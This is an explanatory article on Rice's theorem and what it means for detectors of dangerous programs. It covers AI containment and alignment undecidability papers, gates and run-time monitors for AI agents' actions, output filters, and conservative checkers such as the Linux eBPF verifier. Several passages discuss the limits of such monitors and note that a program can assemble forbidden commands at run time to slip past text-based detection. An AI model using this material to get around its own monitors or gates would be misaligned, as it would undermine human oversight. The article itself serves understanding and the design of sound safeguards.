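# Detecting dangerous programs despite Rice's theorem: conservative, statistical and abstaining detectors

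## What Rice's theorem rules out and what it leaves possible

Rice's theorem is a result in computability theory, the study of which problems a computer can solve given unlimited time and memory. Henry Gordon Rice proved it in his 1951 doctoral dissertation at Syracuse University. It states, roughly, that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property. One such property is "squares its input". Another is "never deletes the user's files", which is why the theorem often comes up in discussions of malware scanners, gatekeepers for AI-written code, and proposals to certify AI systems as safe.

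Rice's theorem rules out the detector for dangerous programs that most people would ask for first. It doesn't rule out every such detector, though people sometimes conclude that it does. Showing exactly which detector it rules out takes a few definitions and a short proof.

### The theorem and its proof

A program is a finite text that runs step by step on an input and either halts with an output or runs forever. The theory assumes a language that can express any computation, including simulating other programs, as all common programming languages can. It sets no limit on memory or running time.

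A semantic property depends only on what a program does, so two programs that behave identically on every input either both have the property or both lack it. "Returns 0 on every input" is a semantic property, but "contains an if-statement" is not, because a programmer can usually rewrite the code without the if-statement and keep the same behaviour. A property is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. An exact decider for a property is an algorithm that halts on every program and correctly answers whether the program has the property.

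In these terms, Rice's theorem is one line: no non-trivial semantic property has an exact decider.

The proof builds on an older result about the halting problem, which is to determine, for a program M and an input w, whether M ever halts on w. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no exact decider for this problem exists. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives a compact version of the argument. Suppose there were such a decider, D. Then a programmer could write a program G that takes the text of any program, uses D to check whether that program halts when given its own text, and does the opposite, looping forever if D outputs yes and halting if D outputs no. When G is given its own text, it therefore loops if D's output is that G halts, and halts if D's output is that G loops. D is wrong either way, so D cannot exist.

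Now suppose a company wants an exact decider for programs that wipe the disk. Take any M and w, and write this program, which ignores its own input:

```
def p(input):
    simulate M on w    # internally: nothing M does reaches the real disk
    wipe_disk()
```

The program p wipes the disk only after its simulation of M on w ends, so p is dangerous exactly when M halts on w. If we had an exact decider for disk-wiping, we could solve the halting problem for any M and w by writing the corresponding p and giving its text to the decider, without ever running p. But the halting problem has no exact decider, so disk-wiping has none either.

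The same argument works for any non-trivial semantic property, not only those involving disks. Suppose a program that loops forever on every input lacks the property. Some program q has it, so we replace the last line of p with "now run q on the input". The new program behaves exactly like q if M halts on w and loops forever otherwise, so it has the property exactly when M halts on w. If the endless loop has the property, we instead choose a q that lacks it, and the new program has the property exactly when M doesn't halt on w.

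Rice stated his theorem for the function a program computes from input to output, whereas wiping a disk is an action the program takes along the way. But Pérez-Acle proves the same impossibility for any rule that permits some programs and forbids others based only on their visible actions.

Programs that are hard to classify can look ordinary. One of Pérez-Acle's examples checks each even number from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. That program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which has been an open problem since the eighteenth century. There is no counterexample below 4 × 10^18, so the program will not perform the forbidden operation in any test run of practical length.

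### Dropping the conditions one at a time

Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that handles all programs, always halts with a verdict, is never wrong, and judges behaviour. Removing any one of these conditions makes the problem solvable, usually in a trivial way.

Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that always reaches a verdict and is both sound and complete. A sound detector never accepts a program that violates the property being checked, and a complete one accepts every program that satisfies it. Rejecting every program is sound but useless, since it rejects all the safe ones too, while accepting every program is complete but not sound. A conservative checker keeps soundness and gives up completeness by accepting only the programs it can prove safe and rejecting the rest, including some safe ones.

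Randomisation doesn't help with this condition. Pérez-Acle points out that a randomised detector that gave the right verdict on each program with probability at least 2/3 could be converted into a deterministic one that is always right. The deterministic detector would simulate the randomised one on longer and longer sequences of coin tosses until one verdict had gathered more than half of the total probability, then return that verdict. A 1% error rate reported for a real detector must therefore be an average over some collection of programs, not a guarantee for each program, and it may be a poor guide to the error rate on a different collection.

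The requirement that a detector always halt with a verdict is just as easy to give up. A detector that outputs "don't know" for every program halts and never makes a mistake. A more interesting detector runs the program and raises an alarm if it wipes the disk. Every alarm is correct, and every dangerous program that, like p, does the same thing on every input eventually sets one off. But if a safe program runs forever, so does the detector, without ever declaring the program safe.

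Rice's theorem applies to detectors that must judge all programs, so restricting the programming language can make exact detection possible. If the language has no disk commands, a detector for disk-wiping can accept every program and always be right. Commenters in the forum thread *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* point to a less trivial example, languages such as Coq, whose type checker accepts only programs that halt. This makes more work for programmers, because the checker also rejects some halting programs until someone rewrites them or supplies a proof.

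The condition people most often overlook is that a single algorithm must be correct about every program. Any one program has an exact decider, because one of two one-line algorithms, "print safe" and "print dangerous", is correct about it. This is true even of the Goldbach program, although nobody knows which of the two is correct. Undecidability in Rice's sense is therefore a property of infinite families of programs, and the safety of one particular program can't be undecidable in that sense. For one program, a developer wants a proof or good evidence, and the theorem rules out neither.

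The remaining condition is that the property concerns behaviour. A detector that flags every program whose text contains the command `wipe_disk` always halts, covers all programs, and is never wrong about whether the command appears in the text. But that is not quite the property anyone cares about. The detector will flag p even when M never halts, and it will miss a program that assembles the command from pieces at run time.

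So one line of code is enough to write a detector that the theorem doesn't rule out. It is hard to write one that clears enough safe programs for people to tolerate it while letting few or no dangerous ones through.

### How the theorem entered the AI debate

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) brought this line of argument to a wide audience in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They ask whether people could contain a superintelligence, a hypothetical machine far more capable than any human, by checking each of its actions in advance and blocking the harmful ones. Their checker is a function, Harm(R, D), that returns TRUE if running program R on input D would harm humans. To prove that no such function is computable, they build a program, HaltHarm, that runs an arbitrary machine T on an input I and then performs a harmful act. HaltHarm does harm exactly when T halts on I, so computing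 Harm would solve the halting problem. The proof is correct and works the same way as the disk-wiping proof.

To extend this result to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent program must be able to simulate any machine, and that its input, the state of the world, may contain any program. They infer that containing the superintelligence would require solving the harm problem in full generality. In their view, formal verification, the practice of proving programs correct, works only for highly restricted programs such as train schedulers and cannot be used for this purpose.

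Within weeks, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge replied with *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which accepts the proof but disputes the conclusion. The theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers study particular ones. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Researchers have verified a working operating system, and developers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which holds that powerful AI systems are uncontainable, grants that the result covers "only" arbitrary programs.

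This reply seems right about the headline claim, but its appeal to particular programs is weaker than it looks. A Python interpreter is one fixed program that anyone can inspect, yet no algorithm can determine for every input whether the interpreter will do harm, because the input can be any program. The same is true of any system that runs whatever code it receives. For such systems, the reply depends on its point about design, which is that nobody has to build them that way or leave them unrestricted. CSER also observes that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. That is reassuring when the programmers are honest, but much less so for a detector that screens programs from people who may be trying to get past it.

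Alfonseca and colleagues are more careful in the body of their paper than the press coverage suggested. They note that people run billions of unverified programs every day without disaster, and that in practice deciding whether a machine is harmful has, at best, an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". Even this is imprecise, because a conservative checker makes mistakes only on safe programs.

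Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that containment isn't a semantic property. A machine might write a secret into its working memory, where an observer could read it, then erase it and produce a harmless output. A second machine might produce the same outputs without ever accessing the secret. If only the second counts as contained, containment depends on how a machine computes, and Rice's theorem doesn't apply. Fox is right about that, but he still expects containment to be undecidable, and a reduction from the halting problem supports him. A program that simulates a machine M on input w and then outputs a secret is contained exactly when M never halts on w, as long as the simulation itself leaks nothing.

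Researchers first applied the theorem to containment and have since applied it to alignment, which means that an AI system behaves as people intend. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) use Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. They conclude that developers can instead build systems from a finite set of operations that they have already proved aligned, and can require that the systems always halt. The architecture then guarantees alignment, so nobody has to test for it afterwards. This approach drops the "all programs" condition described above.

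In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) considers the problem of deciding whether a system keeps to some non-trivial alignment property on every input it could receive. The problem is undecidable for architectures that can express any computation. For feedforward neural networks it is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) makes the most sweeping claims. Its main theorem is that no universal procedure can certify the safe behaviour of a highly expressive AI "infallibly, completely, and tractably". The paper relies on Rice's theorem for unlimited inputs and, for finite hardware, on a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot, which implies that no algorithm can certify a property across all possible finite configurations at once.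 It also considers systems that modify themselves, treating one self-modification as a computable step that turns the current program into the next one and assuming that the next program's behaviour depends only on the current program's behaviour. Whether the step leaves the safety verdict unchanged is then a semantic property of the current program. Wherever that property is non-trivial, Rice's theorem applies, so no algorithm can predict in general whether safety will survive the next step.

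These proofs are valid, but they concern exact deciders over all programs, all configurations or all possible successors. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an algorithm can check one fixed finite system, and that developers could halt a self-modifying system after each change and check it again. From this he argues, against Melo and colleagues, that finite, halting machines only move the difficulty from the single system to the whole class of systems it might become. This objection is fair if developers let the system change in any way, but it is weak if they restrict which changes are allowed.

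Two of his further claims are too strong. He argues that any verifier that finishes can inspect only a bounded part of a system's behaviour, so a violation could always lie outside that part. This is true of testing, but a verifier that reads the code can cover every input at once. For example, the text of `return 0` shows what the program does on all of its infinitely many inputs. He also defines a "faithful" verifier as one that certifies every system whose observed behaviour is entirely correct, and holds that unfaithful verifiers add no trust. But a conservative checker is unfaithful by design, because it rejects some safe systems. Those rejections make it less useful, but they don't make its acceptances less trustworthy.

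Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, is pessimistic about alignment overall but draws only a limited conclusion from this group of results. He writes that they are worst-case results, which limit the prospects of a general procedure but do not imply that every restricted system or property is hard to verify.

### Finite machines

Taken literally, Rice's theorem does not apply to any deployed language model, because the theorem assumes unlimited memory. A language model has fixed weights, a fixed vocabulary of tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes) and a maximum context length. It can therefore receive only finitely many inputs, and it processes each in a bounded number of steps. An exact decider exists for any precisely defined property of its answers, namely a program that runs the model on every possible input and checks the answers.

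With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context of 1,000, far shorter than current models accept, there are about 10^4,699 full-length inputs, too many to check. Pérez-Acle makes the same point for programs in general. A program with m bits of state has at most 2^m configurations, so if it runs for 2^m steps without performing the forbidden operation, it has repeated a configuration and will loop forever without performing it. For a program with 300 bits of state, this check could take about 10^90 steps.

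Cleverer methods than brute force exist, but they aren't guaranteed to be fast in general. Pérez-Acle proves that in the worst case an always-correct checker can do little better than run the program for the whole period, and Gumbau Mezquita shows that checking even one fixed finite system can be PSPACE-hard, which is at least as difficult as NP-hard. Großmann collects similar hardness results for neural networks. These results all concern worst cases, so other methods may still work well on the systems people actually build. But they show that a check isn't necessarily practical just because the system is finite.

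The finiteness argument is also limited to the model on its own. Once developers give the model a tool for running code, or files that it can keep extending, only the hardware limits the combined system's memory, so the theory's assumption of unlimited memory fits the combined system better. And if the model writes a Python program for a gatekeeper to approve, Rice's theorem applies to the language the program is written in, even though the model is finite.

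### Which answer counts as positive

Any practical detector will make mistakes or abstain. A mistake is a false positive if the detector rejects a safe program or action or flags it as dangerous, and a false negative if it lets a dangerous one through. A sound checker therefore has no false negatives, and a complete one has no false positives.

Much of the literature on certification uses the opposite convention, because the desired result there is a certificate of safety. Papers on AI containment and alignment also differ in their conventions. The Harm function of Alfonseca and colleagues returns TRUE for a harmful program, while the verifier in Gumbau Mezquita returns True for a safe one. A false positive under one convention is a false negative under the other.

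| What the detector did | If "positive" means flagged as dangerous | If "positive" means certified as safe |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a safe program | False positive | False negative |
| Accepted a dangerous program | False negative | False positive |

The meaning of "sound" can shift in the same way. Pérez-Acle uses two lists, one of permitted programs and one of forbidden ones, and calls the pair sound if neither list contains a program that belongs on the other. For the permitted list, this is soundness as defined above. For the forbidden list, it means that the list contains no safe programs, so there are no false positives.

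The meaning of a vendor's claim that its detector has no false positives depends on what counts as a positive. If a positive is a certificate of safety, the claim means that no dangerous program will ever receive one, which is a serious guarantee. If a positive is an alarm, the claim means only that safe programs never trigger one, which is true even of a detector that accepts every program.

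## Choosing the property to check and the error to allow

Anyone who builds a detector has to choose which property to check and which errors people can tolerate. These choices depend on each other, because the property limits which errors a detector can avoid. A detector that watches a program for long enough can catch every violation of the rule "never wipe the disk" without false alarms, but no detector can do this for the rule "always answer eventually", even with unlimited time.

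### Three rules and their evidence

A set of programs is confirmable if some procedure eventually outputs yes for every member and never outputs yes for a non-member. On a non-member, the procedure may run forever. Equivalently, every member has a certificate, which is finite evidence of membership that a checker can verify in finite time. For a program that wipes the disk, the certificate can be a number of steps. The checker runs the program for that many steps and checks whether it wipes the disk.

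If the programs that obey a rule and the programs that break it were both confirmable sets, we could decide the rule exactly by running the two confirming procedures side by side until one returned yes. Rice's theorem rules this out for any non-trivial rule about behaviour, so at least one of the two sets is not confirmable. The same reasoning applies to halting, which is also undecidable. Running a machine M on an input w confirms that it halts whenever it does, so no procedure can confirm every case in which M runs forever on w.

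Pérez-Acle uses this fact to examine three rules that a gatekeeper might apply to code written by an AI assistant. His paper is a single-author preprint, but these proofs are short enough to check by hand.

A procedure can confirm every violation of the rule "never perform a forbidden action", as the disk example shows, but no procedure can confirm every case of compliance. The program from the proof of Rice's theorem wipes the disk only after simulating M on w, so it is safe exactly when M never halts on w. A procedure that confirmed every safe program would therefore also confirm every case of non-halting, which is impossible.

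The rule "never let the output depend on a secret" is harder to check. In Pérez-Acle's version, a program receives a secret bit, 0 or 1, and publishes a sequence of values. It complies if the complete sequence is the same for both secrets. An observer sees the values and their order but not their timing. Running the program once with each secret confirms a leak if the two sequences disagree at some position, but some leaks never produce such a disagreement. Suppose a program publishes a single 0 when the secret is 0, and when the secret is 1, it simulates M on w and publishes a 0 only if M halts. This program leaks exactly when M never halts, and no finite run can show that the 0 will never appear. Compliance can't be confirmed in general either, because a program that simulates M on w and then publishes the secret complies exactly when M never halts.

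The rule "always answer eventually" requires a valid answer on every input, with no deadline. A program that simulates M and then answers breaks this rule exactly when M never halts, so violations aren't confirmable. A second program shows that compliance isn't confirmable either. On input n, it simulates M for n steps, then loops forever if M has halted and answers 0 otherwise. This program answers every input exactly when M never halts. If M halts after 500 steps, for example, the program fails on every input from 500 upwards.

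For secrecy and for answering, then, any detector that is never wrong must leave some compliant programs and some violating programs without a verdict.

A slightly stricter rule can be easier to check. If the secrecy rule also forbids differences in timing, every leak appears at a definite step, and a gatekeeper who runs both copies in parallel will find it. The gatekeeper can then confirm violations of the secrecy rule, but still not compliance. If each answer has a deadline of a million steps, the gatekeeper can confirm both, because a program can read only a limited part of its input in that time, which leaves finitely many cases to try. However, the stricter rules also forbid programs that publish the same values at different speeds and programs that give correct answers late.

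### Which rules evidence can confirm

Pérez-Acle also gives an exact test for whether a set of programs is confirmable. The test applies to the set of programs that obey a rule, or the set that break it, as long as the rule depends only on visible behaviour. A finite record lists what a program visibly did on finitely many inputs. The set is confirmable if and only if an algorithm can generate a list of finite records such that a program belongs to the set exactly when its behaviour contains one of the records, possibly followed by more behaviour.

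A confirmable set must therefore meet two conditions:

- A member that goes on to do more must remain a member. Safe programs fail this condition, because a program that has done nothing wrong so far can still wipe the disk. Leaking programs fail it too. A program that has published a 1 under only one of the two secrets is leaking, but it stops counting as a leak if it later publishes a 1 under the other.
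- Some finite part of a member's behaviour must be enough to make it a member. Programs that answer every input fail this condition, because a finite record covers only finitely many inputs.

The proof again uses the halting problem. Suppose a program p is in the set, but a program q that does everything p does and more is not. We can build a program that behaves like p while silently simulating M, and continues as q if M halts. This program is in the set exactly when M never halts, so the set can't be confirmable. The argument for the other condition is similar, except that the new program stops doing anything when M halts, so it shows only a finite part of p's behaviour.

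Anyone drafting a rule can get a quick first answer by considering a program that runs forever without doing anything visible. Compliance is not confirmable if this program obeys the rule, and violations are not confirmable if it breaks the rule, because every other program looks the same until it does something visible.

Most of this was already known from the Rice-Shapiro theorem, a textbook companion to Rice's theorem, which gives the same characterisation for properties of the function a program computes. Pérez-Acle extends it to actions a program takes while it runs, such as opening a file or publishing a value.

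He therefore advises phrasing a requirement as something the program visibly does, rather than something it never does or always eventually does. One example is "calls the audit hook before any write", where the audit hook is a function that reports to a monitor outside the program. Once a program has called the hook before writing anything, it has met the requirement, and no later action can change that.

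Whether compliance can be confirmed depends on the exact wording of the requirement. Rewording it as "Every write comes after a call to the audit hook" makes compliance impossible to confirm, because the silent program satisfies that version. The requirement must also name particular inputs, since no finite record can show that a program calls the hook on every one of infinitely many inputs.

A more serious limitation is that a program can call the audit hook and then wipe the disk. A confirmable requirement is useful if the act it demands lets something else prevent harm, for example by switching on a monitor that can block the disk command. Otherwise, the gatekeeper can easily confirm that the program meets the requirement but still doesn't know whether it is dangerous.

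### What the gatekeeper has to admit

Most gatekeepers need to let through the programs that people depend on and keep out the dangerous ones. They don't need to recognise every safe program, and it may not matter much whether they accept the rest.

Pérez-Acle makes this precise with two sets. The must-admit set contains the programs that the gatekeeper must let through. The may-admit set contains every program that obeys the rule, including all those in the must-admit set. A separator is a checkable set that contains everything in the must-admit set and nothing outside the may-admit set. He proves that a gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can admit every program it must and none that break the rule exactly when a separator with an exact decider exists. If the gatekeeper may leave some programs waiting forever, a confirmable separator is enough.

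This holds because the set of programs that such a gatekeeper admits is itself a separator and, conversely, anyone with a separator can build the gatekeeper by running the separator's checking procedure and admitting the programs that pass.

As a small example, which extends one of Pérez-Acle's, suppose an office uses an AI assistant only to write two-instruction programs that load a number and return it. There are infinitely many of these, one for each number, and together they form the must-admit set. The gatekeeper admits a program if its text has exactly this form:

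```
load k
return
```

Here is what it does with four submissions:

| Submitted program | Verdict | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Load 7, return | Admit | Correct |
| Wipe the disk, return | Reject | Correct |
| Simulate M on w, then wipe the disk | Reject | Correct if M halts, otherwise a false positive that nobody minds |
| Load 7, load 7 again, return | Reject | A false positive that nobody minds |

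The gatekeeper does not need to know whether M halts. The same list works for the secrecy rule and the answering rule, because every program on it publishes nothing and returns after two steps.

A longer list would admit more programs. If the language doesn't let programs assemble new instructions while they run, the gatekeeper can admit every program whose text contains no forbidden instruction. Pérez-Acle tried this list on every model of a program with three, four or five states. It never admitted a dangerous program, but the share of safe programs it admitted fell from 71.9% at three states to 47.3% at five. The share presumably fell because a larger program has more room for a forbidden instruction that it never reaches.

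Any such list leaves out infinitely many safe programs. If it left out only finitely many, someone could add them, and every safe program could then be confirmed, which is impossible. So whether a separator exists depends on how much the gatekeeper has promised. If even one customer has the right to run any safe program, no separator exists, whatever the other customers need, because the gatekeeper would have to confirm every safe program.

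In practice, the builder therefore has to write down the must-admit set, which is feasible for a payroll system or a device driver. But nobody can list in advance all the programs that users of a general coding assistant will need, so its builder has to estimate from real submissions how many useful programs the gatekeeper rejects.

### Four ways of narrowing the question

Developers have four common ways to make an unanswerable question answerable. Gumbau Mezquita argues that every such measure sacrifices some of the system's freedom to change, the assurance of a prompt verdict, or the exactness of the guarantee. This seems right, but it is less discouraging than he makes it sound, because developers can choose which to give up.

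If a language is restricted enough, a checker can give a correct verdict on every program written in it, but programmers must rewrite safe code that doesn't fit the restrictions. Linux's verifier for small programs loaded into its kernel relies partly on this approach.

Adding a time limit can make an undecidable property decidable. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider show in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006) that a checker that must finish before the program runs can enforce exactly those rules that have an exact decider. "Stops within 100 steps" has one, because a program can read at most 100 symbols of its input in 100 steps, which leaves the checker only finitely many cases to try. "Eventually stops" has no exact decider, but a checker can still prevent violations by accepting only programs that stop within 100 steps, though it then also rejects programs that stop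 after 101.

Adding a time limit to a rule against wiping the disk changes the question to whether the program wipes the disk within that limit. A program that wipes the disk one step later correctly passes the check, so the check protects the disk only if something also stops the program when the limit expires. The Ethereum blockchain does this by giving each transaction a budget of computation, called gas. The check can also be slow, because in the worst case it takes about as long as running the program.

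A gatekeeper can admit only programs that come with a proof of safety. Searching for a proof may never end, so the gatekeeper leaves that to the program's author and only checks the proof, which is a finite task. The gatekeeper rejects a safe program if its author can't prove it safe.

The gatekeeper can **intervene at run time**, letting any program start and stepping in when it is about to break the rule. Hamlen and colleagues use the example of a program that must never write to the boot sector of a hard disk. No checker can decide for every program whether it will ever do so, but a monitor only has to check each step before it runs and stop the program just before a forbidden write.

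Hamlen and colleagues prove that a monitor can enforce a rule only if violations of it are confirmable, and that even then it sometimes can't. This rules out the secrecy rule and the answering rule in the forms given above, though a monitor can enforce a ban on a particular action. Monitors also usually slow the program down, and they may detect a problem only after hours of work that someone then has to undo, whereas a checker rejects the program before it runs.

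Rewriting a program can enforce some rules that monitoring can't. In one of Hamlen and colleagues' examples, a directory contains a file whose existence is secret, and an untrusted program must behave exactly as it would if the file weren't there. No monitor can enforce this, for much the same reason that leaks aren't confirmable. But a rewriter can change the program so that every directory listing it requests omits the file. This prevents the program from reacting to the file, and it changes nothing if the program would have ignored the file anyway, so there is no need to determine which kind of program it is. Developers can use the same idea with AI agents. If they never give an agent a password, the agent can't reveal it, so they don't have to predict whether it would try.

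*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies this theory to AI agents that send emails, transfer money or edit files. A gate inspects each action before it takes effect. It must prevent every violation and never interfere with an agent that is following the policy. Ray proves that a gate can do this if and only if every violation happens at a specific action and the gate can work out from the history whether the next action would violate the policy. A daily cap on payments to each recipient meets this condition, as does a ban on sending anything after the user has revoked access.

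The gate can't enforce the policy "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". If it allows a payment and no confirmation follows, it can't take the payment back. If it blocks the payment, it may interfere with an agent that was about to confirm. Changing the policy to "no payment without an earlier confirmation" makes it enforceable, because the gate can block any payment that lacks one.

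Ray's result assumes that the gate can reliably check whatever the policy depends on. That is reasonable for adding up payments, but not for a third policy in his example, which forbids emailing personal information to unapproved recipients. Software that judges whether a text contains personal information will sometimes be wrong.

### AI systems built from parts that always halt

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these restrictions in a proposal for AI systems. The proposal starts with an ordinary neural network, which always halts because it performs a fixed amount of arithmetic on each input. A finite stack of such layers also always halts. The proposal also assumes a judge function that takes an input and the network's output and returns True if the output is acceptable.

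If inputs have a fixed length, an exact decider can run the network and the judge on all of them, but Melo and colleagues acknowledge that there are too many for this to be practical. They mention a method that requires less computation. It divides the inputs into regions where the network behaves linearly and checks the regions instead.

Their more practical suggestion is a filter. The system runs the judge on each output before releasing it and replaces any output the judge rejects with a stock answer that the judge is known to accept. The judge therefore accepts every output the system releases, and nobody has to examine every possible input. This is intervention at run time. It works for any model that always halts, but it needs extra computation and may make the system less useful when stock answers are frequent.

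The guarantee depends on the judge being correct. Melo and colleagues assume the judge is given and acknowledge that defining it is the main difficulty in practice. A programmer can write a judge in one line for "the output is a number between 0 and 1", but nobody knows how to write one that is always right for "the output won't help anyone hurt people". Using a trained classifier instead brings back the errors that the proof was supposed to remove.

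The guarantee also weakens when the model becomes part of an agent. An agent calls the model repeatedly and may never stop, while the judge examines one output at a time, so outputs that each pass could still cause harm together. To ensure that the agent stops, Melo and colleagues add a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. They also discuss an objective that penalises long running times, but this is a much weaker safeguard because the system could keep running despite the penalty.

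They go too far when they write that guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable. This is true when there are finitely many possible inputs, as in their neural network example, but not in general. Pérez-Acle gives a counterexample in which a program takes a number n, simulates a fixed machine M on a fixed input w for n steps, and returns 1 if M has halted by then and 0 if it hasn't. The program halts for every n, but it returns 0 for every n exactly when M never halts on w, so no algorithm can decide for all such programs whether they always return 0.

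Melo and colleagues also stress that a decidable system isn't necessarily aligned, and that the same filter could be used to build a provably misaligned one. They report no experiments, and their result is best read as a design recommendation to build a limit on running time and a check on outputs into the system from the start. Gumbau Mezquita's objection from the previous section also applies to systems that rewrite themselves, since a proof about one version doesn't automatically cover the next.

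### Deciding who bears the errors

After choosing the property to check, the builder has to decide which errors to allow. A missed disk-wipe may be irreversible, while a rejected program usually takes someone an hour to rewrite. This favours a conservative checker when the rule is precise enough to check this way. But if the checker rejects so many programs that people switch it off, it no longer prevents any damage.

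When the rule depends on a fallible judge, missed violations trade off against wrongly blocked actions. Ray applies a standard statistical result: each rate of missed violations has a lowest achievable rate of wrongly blocked actions, however the detector combines the information it has about each action. To reduce both errors at once, the builder needs better information, such as the agent's earlier actions or the contents of the files it has opened. Ray also points out that a statistical guarantee about missed violations can be worthless in practice, because a gate that blocks everything satisfies it.

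An abstaining detector offers a third possibility, since it can pass difficult cases to someone else. This helps only if someone has time to review them.

| Type of detector | What it promises | Who bears its errors | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | It accepts no program that breaks the rule, provided its model of the language and machine is correct | People whose safe programs it rejects | One miss would be intolerable, the rule is precise, and authors can adapt their programs |
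| Statistical | Its error rate stays within a stated bound on cases like those used to measure it | People whose safe actions it blocks, and people harmed by the dangerous ones it misses | The rule needs judgement, new cases resemble the tested ones, and an occasional miss is survivable |
| Abstaining | When it gives a verdict, the verdict is correct or has a stated error rate | Reviewers who must handle the "don't know" cases, and users who wait for them | A slower but more reliable check is available for the cases it passes on |

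## Building a checker that accepts only what it can prove safe

A conservative checker accepts or rejects a program before it runs, and any program it accepts must be safe on every input. Testing inputs one at a time can't establish this if there are infinitely many. Most conservative checkers instead carry out the program's steps on whole sets of values, a technique called abstract interpretation. Patrick and Radhia Cousot published its general theory in 1977.

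### Computing with sets of values

The following program is safe, because y is always 0:

```
x = read_input()    # always between 0 and 10
y = x - x
if y > 0:
    wipe_disk()
```

Interval analysis, the simplest kind of abstract interpretation, records only the lowest and highest value that each variable could have. It works through the program like this:

1. The input lies between 0 and 10, so x gets the interval [0, 10].
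2. If a lies in [p, q] and b lies in [r, s], then a − b lies in [p − s, q − r]. For x − x, this rule gives [0 − 10, 10 − 0], so y gets the interval [−10, 10].
3. The disk command runs only if y is greater than 0. Part of [−10, 10] is greater than 0, so the checker can't rule the command out, and it rejects the program.

This is a false positive. The subtraction rule does not account for both operands being the same variable, so it allows y = 10, which would require x to be 10 and 0 at the same time.

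A checker can avoid this mistake by tracking how variables are related. For example, it can write x as 5 + 5e, where e is an unknown number between −1 and 1. Then y is (5 + 5e) − (5 + 5e), which is 0, and the checker accepts the program. But it has to store a coefficient for every unknown that a variable depends on, instead of two numbers per variable. Another common method stores a bound on the difference between every pair of variables. For a program with 1,000 variables, it stores about a million bounds, and updating them can take about a billion steps.

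Even the checker that uses more computation rejects some safe programs. Suppose the second line is y = x\*x − x\*x. Each square contains e², which is not a multiple of e, so the checker replaces each e² with its own new unknown. The two squares then no longer cancel, and the checker rejects the program.

An interval checker also loses information at branches and loops. If one branch leaves x in [0, 1] and another leaves it in [9, 10], the checker continues with [0, 10] after they rejoin, although x can never be 5. In a loop, the checker reanalyzes the body until the intervals stop growing. Since they might grow forever, it replaces any bound still growing after a few rounds with infinity, which guarantees that the analysis ends.

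Despite these losses, the checker is sound if the set each rule produces contains every value the real operation could produce from the values the rule was given. In any real run, the variables' values then start inside the checker's sets and stay inside them at every step. If a run reached the disk command, the checker's sets at that point would contain its values, so if the checker finds that no values can reach the command, no run reaches it. Extra values in the sets can make the checker reject a safe program but can't make it accept a dangerous one.

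Type systems apply the same idea with coarser sets, such as "whole numbers" and "texts". Java's type checker rejects a program that assigns a text to a whole-number variable, even if that line never runs. Some languages offer a way around the checker. Rust's compiler proves that ordinary code uses memory safely, but programmers can mark a block as `unsafe` and take responsibility for some of the checks themselves.

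### The Linux eBPF verifier

Linux contains the most prominent conservative checker in everyday use. The eBPF system lets developers load small programs into the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for tasks such as filtering network traffic or watching for attacks. A faulty program there could crash the machine or give an attacker control of it, so a verifier checks each program before the kernel runs it.

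The verifier follows the paths through the compiled program one instruction at a time. For each register (a small storage slot in the processor), it records whether the value is a number or a memory address and what range the value could fall in. It rejects the program if some path might access memory outside the permitted areas, read a register before the program has stored anything in it, or use an address that might point to nothing. It also rejects the program if it would have to analyze more than a million instructions.

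These rules protect the kernel's memory but put few limits on what a program can be used for. A program that discards every network packet will pass if it follows the rules.

The verifier also rejects safe programs, often for the same reason that interval analysis rejects x − x. *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement* (Sun, 2025), a proposal to the Linux developers, analyses a program that uses a number as an index into a 501-byte table. The program copies the number, checks that the copy is at most 499, and then uses the lowest nine bits of the original as the index. The check on the copy also limits the original, so the index never exceeds 499. But the verifier applies the limit only to the copy, so it calculates that the nine-bit index could be as large as 511, which is outside the table, and rejects the program.

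#### Asking for a proof when the analysis gets stuck

Sun's proposal adds a second stage to the verifier. When a check fails, the kernel re-analyzes the instructions that led to it and records exactly what they compute. It then derives a logical formula whose proof would settle the check. An automated prover outside the kernel searches for a proof, and the kernel checks any proof it finds.

In one of Sun's examples, a register can hold only 0 or −134, and the program reads an uninitialised register only if the first register holds −136. The verifier computes a range for the first register that includes −136, so it follows a path that no run can take and reports an error. The prover returns a 715-step proof that the path is impossible, the kernel checks each step, and the program passes.

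This is a form of proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee developed in the 1990s. In the original version, a program comes with a proof that the whole program is safe, while Sun's kernel requires proofs only where its own analysis fails. Either way, nobody has to trust the person, prover or language model that wrote the proof. A faulty prover can cause false positives by failing to find valid proofs, but it can't make a correct proof checker accept a dangerous program. This matters because, by Sun's count, provers of this kind contain more than 500,000 lines of code, compared with about 5,000 for the proof checker. The largest proofs in his tests, at 8.4 megabytes, took less than about three seconds to check.

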